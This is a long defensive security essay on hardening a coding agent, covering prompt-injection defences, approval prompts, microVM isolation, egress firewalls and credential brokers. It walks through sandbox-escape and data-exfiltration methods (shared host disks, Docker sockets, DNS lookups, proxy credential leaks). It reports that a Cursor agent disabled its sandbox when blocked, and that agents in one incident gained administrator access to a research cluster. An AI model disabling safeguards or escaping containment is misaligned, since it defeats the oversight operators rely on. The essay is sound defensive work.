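Nobody yet knows how to reliably turn a request in ordinary language into a correct policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a policy is correct if it matches the request on every action in every situation the system could reach. This is hard to check because words like "sensitive" have no definition that a program can apply, and any automatic comparison between a sentence and a set of rules will sometimes be wrong.

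The user's request can also change partway through a task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a comment on GitLab issue 745, then for a summary of the issue. The system can clear the agent's context and write a new policy, which is secure but discards useful work. Or it can keep the context, but then it writes the new policy with untrusted text still in the context.

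CapLite, a system by Xu and colleagues, avoids the problem by not letting the model help write the rules. It derives them from the tools' descriptions and permits a change only if the recipient, amount or object appears in the user's own words. None of 13,935 attack attempts succeeded, but the agent completed 29.0% of the attacked tasks, compared with 50.2% for the undefended agent.

Writing a policy by hand doesn't remove the difficulty either. The company can forbid changes to its release settings because those are named files. But a maintainer has to catch changes that weaken a safety check, because the company can't write a rule that depends on what the changed line means.

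### Would a robust model be enough?

These controls cost money and reduce the number of tasks the system completes, and better models might make them unnecessary. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) offers some support for this. It tested a recent model with no extra defence against a selection of older injection attacks, and the model resisted all of them. If models keep improving, the company could be paying three times as much for protection against attacks that no longer work.

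The same tests show why old attacks are a poor guide. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against the undefended model. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks, while the PromptArmor filter reduced it to 7.5% and completed 90%. These percentages are consistent with about 40 cases, so the gap between CaMeL and the filter may be only two attacks. On these numbers, an operator who cares mainly about completing tasks could reasonably prefer the filter.

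Outside enforcement is worthwhile even if a model resists most attacks. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the other 1%, and nobody can prove in advance which requests those are. OpenAI, whose business depends on agents, appears not to expect a complete fix for prompt injection. According to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*, the company compares it to scams, which people can reduce but not eliminate.

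Limits on the token also protect against model errors and hostile packages, which a model's resistance to injection doesn't address. Another advantage of rules is that engineers can read them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a narrowed policy still blocks everything it blocked before, whereas a newly trained model may resist one attack better and another worse.

Still, the objection is correct that a robust model is worth having. The policy can't distinguish a good patch from a subtly bad one, so the model's resistance to manipulation is one of the few defences against a bad patch before a maintainer sees it. The company should choose a robust model but set the agent's permissions as if the model were easy to manipulate.

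### What approval prompts can do

A person can also judge what an action means. Many coding agents ask the user for approval before they do something risky, but NVIDIA warns that users get used to these requests and approve them without looking.

The design of the prompts often makes this worse. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes research by Adversa AI on Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. When a developer opens a project, each tool asks whether to trust it, and the default answer is yes. Trusting the project also lets it start helper programs with the developer's permissions. An earlier version of Claude Code's prompt warned about this and let the developer trust the project without the helpers, but Anthropic removed that choice. On a build server nobody is there to answer, so Claude Code skips the question.

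Two vendors pointed to such prompts when they responded to an October 2026 study by Forever Security. The study tested whether the browsers built into five coding assistants still followed three basic browser security rules. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, each vendor had loosened its browser so that the AI could preview a developer's work or read a tab's contents. As a result, a local file in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop could read the rest of the disk, including keys and passwords. In Cursor, a web page could get the agent to run a command after a single keypress of approval. Copilot's browser could display a false address.

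| Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Anthropic declined Forever's report of 23 July, citing the trust prompt, but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later |
| VS Code | Microsoft declined the report for the same reason; no fix by 29 October |
| Codex | OpenAI had not replied to a report of 27 July; no fix by 29 October |
| Cursor | Patched on 1 October, three weeks after the report, without a reply |
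| GitHub Copilot | Fixed on 13 October, before Forever had filed a report |

The vendors say that a developer who trusts a project has accepted the risk of what is in it. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, answers that the tools are unusable without that trust, so everyone grants it and the prompt offers "zero protection to the user". He is probably right that a prompt isn't much of a check if only one answer lets the developer use the tool. But the study tested software, not how people respond to prompts, so "everyone" is his impression. Forever also sells protection against attacks on coding agents.

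When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. This result matters more for the company than the dispute about trust, because approvals and sandboxes can't reliably restrict an agent that can switch them off.

### Eight thousand commands a day

The bug-fixing agent handles 200 reports a day and runs about 40 commands for each. If a person had to approve every command, there would be 8,000 approvals a day. At 10 seconds each, they would take about 22 hours, which is full-time work for nearly three people. Ten seconds is also too short to work out what an unfamiliar command does.

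Asking only about changes in permission would greatly reduce the number of questions. Shi and colleagues found that 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. If the company's agent produced one update per command and the same share needed approval, there would still be 480 questions a day, enough to get anyone into the habit of approving them.

The company does better to sort actions by their worst result and save its people for the few where judgement is useful.

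| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read, edit, build and test inside the container | Allow | The container limits the damage |
| Push the report's own branch and open a pull request | Allow | Nothing reaches users until a maintainer merges it |
| Install a package version already on the company's list | Allow | Somebody has already checked it |
| Add a new package or network address | Ask | It opens a new way in or out |
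| Change build or release settings in a patch | Ask | The change could affect every later release |
| Merge a pull request | Ask | Users will run the code |
| Use another repository, read a credential or change the policy | Refuse | No bug report needs it |

Suppose this produces 10 requests a day for packages, addresses and settings, each taking three minutes, and 30 of the 200 reports lead to a pull request that takes ten minutes to review. The total is five and a half hours. That is still a lot of work, but maintainers would have to review those changes whoever wrote them, and they now see each change when it is finished instead of in 40 fragments.

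The harness should build each approval prompt from the tool call itself, because the model's explanation may repeat what an attacker told it. The default answer should be no, and the harness should refuse if nobody answers. NVIDIA advises against letting one approval cover later actions of the same kind, so an approved package should go on the allowlist with its exact version.

Nobody will look at the commands inside the container, which means that the company is relying on the container to hold whatever they do.

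## Isolate the code that the system runs

Whether the container confines the code inside it depends on how much that code shares with the host and on which folders and services the company has connected to the container. Most of the sandbox escapes that researchers published in July 2026 used those connections.

### Five levels of isolation

A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or send data, and Linux has more than 300 system calls. A flaw in the code behind any one of them may let a program take over the kernel and then the whole machine. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel they let a program reach.

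The lightest method restricts an ordinary process. Seccomp, a Linux feature, attaches a filter to a process, and the kernel runs the filter before carrying out each system call. The filter can block a type of call, but it can't check which file a call would open, because it receives only the memory address of the file's name. Bubblewrap, a small open-source program, limits file access by starting a command with a view of the file system that contains only listed folders. To escape, an attacker has to find a gap in these rules or a flaw in a system call they allow.

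A container puts more barriers around a process but still uses the host's kernel. Namespaces give the process its own view of files, other processes, network connections and user accounts. Control groups cap the memory and processor time it can use. To escape, an attacker needs a flaw in the kernel or the container runtime, or a careless setting. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runc, a runtime that many agent sandboxes depend on. Runc left open a reference to a folder on the host, and a malicious container could use it to reach the host's files. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

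gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that answers the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker has to take over gVisor and then find a flaw that those few calls can reach. gVisor doesn't reproduce all of Linux, however, so some software won't run on it.

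A microVM has its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features keep that kernel out of the host's memory. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies a few simulated devices such as a disk and a network card. An attacker who controls everything inside the microVM still needs a flaw in the monitor or in the host's virtualisation code to break into the host. Prasakis (2026) notes in *SideKernel* that Amazon's cloud uses Firecracker microVMs for two services, and that companies that rent out sandboxes for agents use them too.

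A separate physical machine shares no kernel or memory with the systems it protects. To reach those systems from it, an attacker has to cross the network or use an account that works on both sides, so a spare laptop logged in to the company's cloud account offers much less protection than it seems to.

Firecracker's developers at Amazon reported in 2020 that a microVM started running application code in under 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 MB of memory overhead. Young and colleagues compared gVisor with ordinary containers in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019) and found large slowdowns, especially in opening files. gVisor's file handling has changed since then, so teams considering it should run their own speed tests. Table entries without a year are rules of thumb.

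| Isolation | Shared with the host | Start-up | Overhead | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, apart from the calls that the rules refuse | Almost none | Very low | Good until a program needs something that the rules refuse |
| Container | The whole kernel | Usually under a second | Low | Good for Linux software |
| gVisor | The kernel, through a limited set of calls | Usually under a second | System calls 2.2 times slower, file opening up to 216 times slower (2019) | Some Linux features missing |
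| MicroVM | The processor, the monitor and the host's virtualisation code | Under 125 ms (2020) | Under 5 MB of memory each (2020) | Good for Linux software, if the host supports virtualisation |
| Separate machine | The network and any shared accounts | Minutes, for a newly rented machine | A whole machine, even when idle | Complete |

### A virtual machine with the whole disk attached

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs inside a Linux virtual machine when it works locally on a Mac, which should be one of the stronger kinds of isolation. On 23 July 2026 the company Accomplish AI disclosed that the agent could still read and write files all over the Mac, including login keys and cloud credentials.

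The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes two causes of the escape. The virtual machine had a writable connection to the Mac's entire file system that only the virtual machine's administrator was supposed to use. Its Linux kernel also had a flaw, CVE-2026-46331, that let an ordinary user become administrator. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-008 Traffic Control Privilege Escalation* (2026) traces this flaw to a missing bounds check in code that manages network traffic, which let a user corrupt the kernel's in-memory copies of files.

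The attack didn't have to break out of the virtual machine, because the Mac was configured to share its files with it. A virtual machine's main advantage is that it protects the host even when an attacker controls the kernel inside. Cowork's design lost that advantage because it relied on the inner kernel to guard the host's files.

Linux developers fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, and Red Hat has released fixes for its affected Enterprise Linux versions. According to Ubuntu's *pedit COW kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*, access rules in Ubuntu 26.04 also block it. But a kernel fix protects a virtual machine only once somebody installs it there. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that the researchers advise sharing only the folders the user has connected, or at least making the shared disk read-only. Sharing fewer folders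 is much better because it will also limit the damage from the next kernel flaw, whereas a read-only disk would still let an attacker copy the keys.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix, though the next version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default. People who run it locally remain exposed unless they change the settings. Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 Mac users were affected.

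The July press reports all concern this one case. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* dates the fix to mid-June, about five weeks before the disclosure. Its title could suggest a different case, because "zero-day" means a flaw that has no fix yet.

### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

An agent can also affect the host without reading or writing anything outside its own folder. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), written for Pillar Security, reports seven findings about four coding tools. In almost every case, the agent wrote something it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran it or acted on it. This is easy in software projects because their folders contain settings that determine which commands editors and other tools run.

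| Cause | Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox allowed every operation that wasn't on a list of forbidden ones | Antigravity | Google accepted the report but downgraded it as hard to exploit |
| The agent could reach Docker's control socket | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |
| A Python extension outside the sandbox ran an interpreter that the agent could modify | Cursor | Fixed |
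| The rules recognised Git's settings folders only by their usual name | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| A list of safe commands took no account of their arguments | Codex | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| The host ran commands from a settings file in the project | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| The host ran tasks from an editor's settings file in the project | Antigravity | Google accepted the report but downgraded it as hard to exploit |

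Pillar sells a product that monitors for this kind of handover between an agent and a trusted program, but the vendors' fixes support most of Pillar's findings. Cohen and colleagues recommend that buyers ask vendors what the agent can write and which programs on the host trust it. They also recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible.

Protecting only the settings files that already exist isn't enough. Vulners' *CVE-2026-25725 Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* describes a bubblewrap-based sandbox that failed to protect a settings file if the file didn't exist when the sandbox started. The parent folder was writable, so the agent could create the file. Version 2.1.2 of Claude Code fixes this.

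The bug-fixing agent would have a similar weakness if the harness ran Git in the folder where the agent had worked, because Git's settings can include commands. The harness should copy only the changed source files into its own clean copy of the repository and run Git there. Maintainers face the same risk when they open the agent's branch in an editor on their own computers. They can avoid it by reading the changes on the code-hosting website.

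### The control socket, the GPU and leftovers

Programs start and stop Docker containers through a control socket, a local connection to Docker. Docker can usually access far more of the host than a container can, so a program with access to the socket can use Docker to open files that the program's own sandbox blocks. Developers sometimes connect the socket to a container so that tests can start a database. It is safer to run the database inside the agent's environment and leave the socket out.

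With GPU access, isolation also depends on a large driver and its tooling, and the flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit showed how these can fail. The bug-fixing agent doesn't need a GPU, so its environment shouldn't have one. A team that needs a GPU can dedicate a whole one to a virtual machine, although not every microVM product supports this.

Reusing an environment lets one task affect the next. A hostile package installed for one bug report could leave behind a changed compiler or a program that keeps running, and the next report's patch would come from a compromised machine. Deleting the environment after each report removes both. Shared caches need the same care, since Cline's release job was exposed through one even though it ran separately from the agent.

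### When a check goes out of date

In a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw, a program checks something and then acts on it after it has changed. Suppose the harness checks that a file in the agent's folder is ordinary source code and then copies it out. If the agent's programs are still running, they could replace the file between the check and the copy. The harness can prevent this by stopping the environment before checking the file, or by making its own copy, then checking and using that copy.

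The same problem would remain even if a seccomp filter could read file names, because another part of the program could change the name in memory after the filter approved it and before the kernel used it.

Sometimes the gap lasts much longer. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* describes a flaw in how Claude Desktop started Cowork's virtual machine. The program checked that the disk image existed and had the right version label, but not that its contents were unchanged. Someone who could already run code in the user's account could alter the image, and later sessions would use the altered version. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) advises upgrading to a version later than 1.2278.0.

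A gap also opens when a page or file changes after the model reads it but before the model acts on it. Rashidi reports that the study *Mind the Gap* tested agents on 66 tasks designed around this problem. The researchers rewrote prompts, monitored files for changes and merged some checks with the actions that followed them, which together cut the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. A later study found similar flaws across ten open-source browser agents. Merging the check with the action is probably the most reliable of the three measures, because it can remove the gap altogether.

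### What the research leaves out

Rashidi's July 2026 review sorts 39 papers on agent execution security into 17 categories. Five of the papers propose ways to isolate agents, and six propose ways to control their permissions. None of these eleven compares isolation with permission control on a shared benchmark, so a company can't look up whether a microVM or narrower permissions would stop more attacks.

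The published results are hard to compare because each team chose its own tests. IsolateGPT, which keeps an assistant's third-party apps apart, added less than 30% overhead on most queries. DeltaBox can save an agent's environment, or return it to an earlier state, in under ten milliseconds. Another system reportedly blocked every high-risk command and undid every change it was asked to undo, but only in its author's own evaluation.

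The review identifies four other gaps:

- Researchers rarely retest their defences against failures seen in real use. A study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were open to bypass, depending on the type of bypass.
- Work on files that change after a check and work on tools that change after approval use different terms and don't cite each other, although both concern outdated checks.
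- Every enforcement method assumes that somebody has written a correct policy.
- No access-control paper deals with agents that take harmless but unrequested actions. In one study, Claude Code did this in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't state what it was authorised to do, and in none when it did.

These gaps are plausible, but the evidence for them is partly indirect. Rashidi infers some of them from missing citations and acknowledges that the search wasn't exhaustive. Rashidi also makes some small errors, such as stating that most of the papers are from 2026, when the preprint's own count is 17 of 39.

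The company doesn't need to wait for the missing comparison, because isolation and permissions protect different parts of its system. A microVM limits what a hostile package can do to the host, and a narrow token limits what anyone can do to the repository.

### SideKernel and the cost of convenience

Many developers run coding agents without a sandbox. In a survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 people who used coding agents (38%) currently ran them in a sandbox, and 35 had never done so. Of those 35, 60% had never considered it. Prasakis recruited respondents informally, and a third of them worked in security, so the share of developers in general who use a sandbox is probably lower. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, the most common complaints were about setting up the environment from scratch, getting network connections to work and sharing files.

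Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs. A developer types one command in a project folder, and SideKernel starts a temporary microVM with a small Linux kernel and that folder attached. Prasakis designed it on the assumption that the agent is hostile and has full control inside the microVM. The agent can request a file from elsewhere on the Mac, but the user has to approve the request outside the sandbox. A program on the Mac keeps the agent's login out of the microVM.

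SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests for features such as pasting an image into a session or keeping installed packages after a restart. Docker Sandboxes, a free product from Docker, also passed 19, and three other microVM sandboxes passed 12 each. Prasakis developed both SideKernel and the tests. The tests didn't measure speed or resistance to attack, so the results are some evidence of convenience but very little evidence of security. SideKernel hasn't had a formal security review.

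Some of the convenient features also weaken the isolation. The project folder is writable from inside the microVM, and Prasakis accepts the risk that an agent might read, change or destroy anything in it. But programs on the Mac also read that folder, so the kind of attack Pillar described may still work. SideKernel's `save` command keeps changes for later sandboxes, so if a user saves after a hostile package has run, whatever the package left behind could carry over. Prasakis lists no risk for this command. Both features are reasonable for a developer at a desk, but an unattended agent that reads public bug reports should have neither.

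### Can any sandbox hold a capable model?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. The strongest evidence for this objection is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, according to the paper. Rashidi also cites SandboxEscapeBench, a test in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses in containers.

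The paper replies that familiar mistakes explain the incident, because the agents' shared package service violated complete mediation, secure information flow and least privilege. It concludes that the incident shows the need for a better implementation, not that containment is impossible.

This reply is only partly convincing, because it's easier to identify which principle was broken after an escape than to find every indirect route out beforehand. OpenAI also had more money and expertise than most companies will have. The paper concedes that such containment is difficult to build and test, particularly when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

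The evidence doesn't show that every sandbox will fail. SandboxEscapeBench uses containers with known weaknesses added deliberately. Its results show that models can exploit a badly built container, which is a good reason to fix the settings, but not that they can escape from a sound one. A model can only attack what it can reach, and a microVM with no shared folders and one tightly restricted connection exposes much less to attack than a package server that many agents share.

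The disagreement is about whether engineers can remove reachable flaws faster than models get better at finding them, which nobody has measured. A company can prepare for either answer by keeping few services within the agent's reach and nothing valuable on the machine where the agent runs, so that even a successful escape gains the attacker little.

### A fresh microVM for every report

For the bug-fixing agent, the company chooses a new microVM for each report, on a host that does nothing else. An ordinary container is too weak because the agent runs strangers' packages every day, and a single kernel flaw could expose the host. gVisor would be stronger, but a test suite opens many files, and opening files was gVisor's slowest operation in 2019. A separate physical machine for each report would be excessive.

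Kata Containers, software that runs each container inside its own microVM, works with the existing container image. The microVM also meets the requirement in SP 800-53 control CM-7(7) to run code with little or no warranty in a confined physical or virtual machine. The harness moves to a different machine, so an attacker who escapes to the host won't find the repository token or the API key there.

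The company also fixes the settings that could undo the isolation:

- The microVM has no shared folders, control socket or GPU. The harness copies the repository in, and copies the changed files out after the agent's programs have stopped.
- Each microVM has limits on memory, processor time and total running time, so one report can't hold up the others.
- Every run starts from a prepared image that the company builds from its approved packages. No run can save changes to that image.
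- The host deletes the microVM and its disk when the report is finished.

Suppose a run takes 15 minutes and an hour of microVM time costs 20 cents. The 200 daily reports then need 50 hours of microVM time a day, which costs $10, before any set-up. Starting 200 microVMs at 125 milliseconds each adds only 25 seconds a day. Preparing the software inside them takes longer, and the table uses assumed times for that.

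| Environment for each report | Extra time per report | Extra time per day | Extra cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same environment, reused | None | None | None |
| Fresh microVM, packages installed each time | 3 minutes | 10 hours | $2.00 |
| Fresh microVM from a prepared image | 15 seconds | 50 minutes | $0.17 |
| Fresh rented virtual machine from a prepared image, at the same hourly price | 75 seconds | 4 hours 10 minutes | $0.83 |

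With a prepared image, using a fresh microVM for every report costs about $5 a month more than reusing one environment, so saving money is a poor reason to reuse it. Maintenance costs far more, at $400 a month if an engineer paid $100 an hour spends four hours updating the host and the image.

Spare capacity is expensive too. The agent uses a little over two microVMs at a time on average, but reports arrive in bursts, so the company might want room for eight. Paying for eight around the clock would cost $38.40 a day, compared with $10 for the time the agent uses. The host also has to support hardware virtualisation, which some rented machines don't offer. A sandbox service that charges only for time used would avoid both problems, but it would let another supplier see the agent's work, which may be acceptable for a public library.

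The microVM still needs a network connection to fetch packages, and code inside it could use the same connection to send data out.

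## Restrict its network access and credentials

A hostile package that can read a secret and contact any server can send the secret out in an ordinary web request, even when the microVM works as designed. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) adds that the code can use the same connection to scan internal networks or attack other people's systems. Tuttle was writing for Vercel, a hosting company that sells sandboxes with a firewall, but the point applies to any sandbox.

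### Refuse connections by default

Egress control starts with a firewall that blocks every outgoing connection except those on an allowlist. The firewall has to run outside the microVM, because code with administrator rights inside could otherwise switch it off. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, which redirects the microVM's connections to it, so programs inside need no special settings and can't opt out.

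The list can contain host names or ranges of network addresses. Host names work better for most web services, because their addresses change or serve many unrelated sites. Address ranges work for any protocol and can block whole private networks. The company needs to use them to block its internal network and the cloud metadata service, which could expose the host's credentials to code in the microVM.

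An allowlist entry often permits more than its author intended. Anyone can open an account on a public code-hosting site, so a program that can reach the site can also upload data to a stranger's account there. Docker Sandboxes, a microVM product for coding agents, had a related flaw, listed among the October 2026 notices in stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*. Docker's proxy added the user's credential to an outgoing request but could leave in place a credential supplied by code in the sandbox. The request could then log in to an attacker's account at an approved service and send data to it. A proxy should remove every credential that comes from the sandbox before adding its own.

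Some products let the operator change the list while a task runs. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) gives an example in which a sandbox can reach GitHub and a package registry during installation and nothing afterwards. Vercel suggests a looser sequence, in which the sandbox has full internet access while it installs packages and is locked down before it runs untrusted code. That suits a team that trusts its packages. For the bug-fixing agent, installing a package can itself run a stranger's code, which would then have full internet access.

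### Name lookups

A firewall that blocks connections may still allow DNS lookups, which the ping attack on Claude Code used. A lookup can reach a server that the domain's owner controls, and the name being looked up can contain data. The owner receives that data even if the firewall then blocks the connection.

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs agents' code, has a sandbox mode that was supposed to have no network access. According to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026), the security company BeyondTrust found that this mode still allowed DNS lookups, which an attacker could use to send data out and commands in. The damage would depend on the cloud permissions the customer had given the service. BeyondTrust reported this in September 2025, and Amazon decided the behaviour was intended. Amazon advises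 customers who need complete isolation to use the mode that runs code in a private virtual network and to filter lookups with a DNS firewall. That advice is sound, but customers had good reason to expect complete isolation from a setting described as "no network access".

Docker Sandboxes had the same gap. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes an allowlist that covered only web traffic, while the sandbox's name server forwarded any lookup without checking the list. Docker disclosed a second gap on the same day in June. Docker Sandboxes blocked ICMP, the protocol behind ping, when it created a sandbox's network, but didn't reapply the block when it rebuilt the network after a restart. A team should therefore test every protocol, and repeat the tests after restarting the machine.

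The usual remedy is a name server that answers only for hosts on the allowlist, which is how Vercel's firewall handles lookups. If the microVM needs only one internal server, the company can write that server's address into the prepared image and refuse all lookups.

### Proxies that read the traffic

TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, encrypts most web traffic, but a firewall can usually still read the host name that a program sends at the start of a connection. Vercel's firewall checks that name and the destination address, then passes the rest through without decrypting it, so it can't check which page the program requests or what it uploads.

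An inspecting proxy can read encrypted requests. When a program in the sandbox contacts a site, the proxy answers in the site's place, using a certificate it has signed itself. The program accepts the certificate because the operator has configured the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate authority, whose key signs such certificates. The proxy then checks the request against the policy and opens its own encrypted connection to the real site. Vercel and Cloudflare both create a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, so a key stolen from one is useless against the others.

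Inspecting decrypted traffic at the proxy lets the operator permit downloads from a site but refuse uploads, or permit a single function of a large service. However, the proxy then has access to unencrypted passwords and private data, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base. Some programs also reject the proxy's substitute certificates. It is reasonable to inspect only traffic to destinations where the rules depend on the content of a request, as Vercel does.

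### When an approved server passes data on

On 12 October 2026, the security start-up AIR published a way for code in a Vercel sandbox to send data past the allowlist. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes the cause in general terms. Vercel's filter controlled which servers the sandbox contacted, but not what those servers did next. A specially made certificate could make an approved server contact an attacker's server and send it data. The sandbox's traffic looked normal because it never connected to the attacker's server directly.

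Vercel had no fix when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October. According to Niv Hoffman, co-founder of AIR, Vercel said it needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to repair the flaw. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley, so this account comes only from AIR, which found the flaw. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited it but couldn't rule that out.

From 18 August to 1 September, Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million in total for ways out of its sandbox, including data leaks past the firewall as well as escapes from the microVM. AIR published its finding six weeks after the contest closed. The weakness appeared to be an old one, so it had evidently remained open despite the contest.

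Operators can't repair other people's servers. An inspecting proxy may help when the sandbox presents a certificate while connecting, because the proxy opens its own connection and wouldn't forward the certificate. It wouldn't help with an approved server that fetches any address named in an ordinary request. Using a short allowlist and keeping secrets out of the sandbox help with both problems.

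### Package mirrors that only serve files

The agents in the July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident escaped through a shared package service, so designers should treat every shared service a sandbox can reach as part of its boundary. GitLab (2026) points out that a package proxy authenticates callers, runs software with vulnerabilities and connects to the public internet. In GitLab's words, an allowlist "hands your AI workload the reach of any destination it can take over".

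An ordinary package proxy needs internet access because it fetches packages from the public registry when the sandbox requests them. The company can use a simpler mirror instead. A separate job, which the sandbox can't contact, downloads approved package versions and copies them into a folder. A web server with no route to the internet and no credentials then provides read-only access to that folder.

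The web server could still have a bug, but an attacker who took it over would get only a folder of public packages, with no network route out. The company must also stop the server from altering the folder, or the attacker could plant a malicious package for the next run. The drawback is that a package outside the folder isn't available until a maintainer approves it, but the company's policy already requires that approval.

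With the mirror in place, the network policy for each microVM is short:

```
MicroVM for report 4127
allow   package mirror     fixed address, read files only
refuse  name lookups
refuse  everything else    all protocols, other microVMs included
```

The harness contacts the tracker, the repository and the model's vendor from its own machine. It also opens the connection to the microVM to send commands and collect their output, so the microVM doesn't need permission to contact the harness.

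### Keep the secrets in a broker

Many agents need to use an account from inside the sandbox. For example, a coding tool running there has to call its model, and the model's vendor expects an API key. If the key is in a file or a setting, every program in the sandbox can read it, and a copy will work from anywhere until somebody cancels the key.

A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the key. The agent sends its request without the key, or with a placeholder. The broker checks the destination, and ideally the type of request, and if they are approved, it adds the real key and forwards the request. It also has to keep the key out of the reply. Another Docker notice from October describes a failure to do this. Docker's software ignored capitalisation in host names when it routed requests but not when it decided which replies to censor, so a request that capitalised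 the name differently could bring real login tokens into the sandbox.

A broker prevents hostile code from copying the key, but the code can still make any request the broker approves while it is running. The broker's rules therefore matter as much as the key's location. Tuttle introduces a sample policy as adding a credential "only for one operation", but the sample specifies only a host, not a path or method, so it would add the credential to every request to that host. Vercel's product supports path and method conditions, but an operator who copied the sample would have to add them.

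### The Docker flaw

Docker Sandboxes uses a broker of this kind. Developers store a key on their own machine, and Docker's software replaces a placeholder with that key (Faisal, 2026, *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*). The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, involved third-party kits. *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (Help Net Security, 2026) presents kits as a way to package agents with their restrictions.

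When a developer approved a kit's use of a service such as OpenAI or GitHub, Docker recorded the destinations that could receive the key "but did not enforce them", according to Docker's description reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026). On later runs, it checked only that the developer had approved the service. If an attacker changed the kit to name a different destination, Docker's proxy sent the key there without requesting approval again. The attack worked only if the developer had already approved the service and then ran the altered kit.

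Docker fixed the flaw, which had been present since version 0.43.0, in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, gives the most detail on the fix. The new version enforces the approved destinations and uses separate approvals for API keys and OAuth logins. It ignores any approval with no recorded destination, so old, incomplete approvals fail safely.

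The flaw affected keys for 13 services. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade, review the approvals they have given and replace their keys if they see anything suspicious. But it also notes that Docker's logs didn't show when the proxy had added a key to a request, so a theft would have looked like normal traffic. Anyone who ran updated third-party kits on an affected version would therefore do better to replace their keys even if they see nothing suspicious. PCQuest notes that the published findings, which were obtained with a test key, don't confirm widespread attacks.

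Docker scored the flaw 5.6 out of 10, and Endor Labs, the security company that found it, scored it 8.2. Docker's score is defensible for developers who use no third-party kits, since they weren't exposed. Endor Labs' score is a better guide for anyone who installs kits and lets them update.

The broker was in the right place and the secret never entered the microVM, but the system still failed complete mediation because the broker's check was missing. A separate egress list that a kit couldn't change should have stopped the request anyway.

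### A separate identity for each agent

Most API keys and access tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, notes that people often give agents their own passwords or long-lived keys because that is the fastest way to get started. The service then can't distinguish the agent from the person, and the agent can do everything the person can.

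Daytona (2026), which provides sandboxes for agents, disclosed in April that code inside a sandbox could steal a credential with all the permissions of the account that had launched it, including access to the organisation's other sandboxes. The audit log would have shown ordinary activity. Within five hours of receiving a report of the flaw, Daytona deployed a fix that removes the credential at its proxy before the request reaches the sandbox.

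Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. They also recommend short-lived tokens that work for one service and a narrow set of actions. A further measure, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), ties a token to a private key that the client keeps. The client signs each request with the key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

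When an agent works for a particular user, it also needs a way to receive some of that user's authority. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets the user grant this authority without sharing a password. The user logs in to the service and approves a list of permissions, and the service gives the agent a token for those permissions alone. If a maintainer who can delete the library's repository asks the agent to fix a bug, the agent's token should still allow it only to propose a change, and the log should record both the agent and the maintainer. A stranger who files a bug report has no authority over the repository to delegate, so for public reports the agent should act under its own identity, with permissions that the company has set in advance.

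Delegated permissions that nobody withdraws are a risk. Trend Micro describes an intrusion, disclosed in April 2026, in which attackers used OAuth tokens from a compromised company, Context.ai, to get into Vercel's internal systems and reach the settings of some customers' projects. A user's approval should therefore expire, and an administrator should be able to see and cancel every approval still in force.

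### What NIST's concept paper proposes

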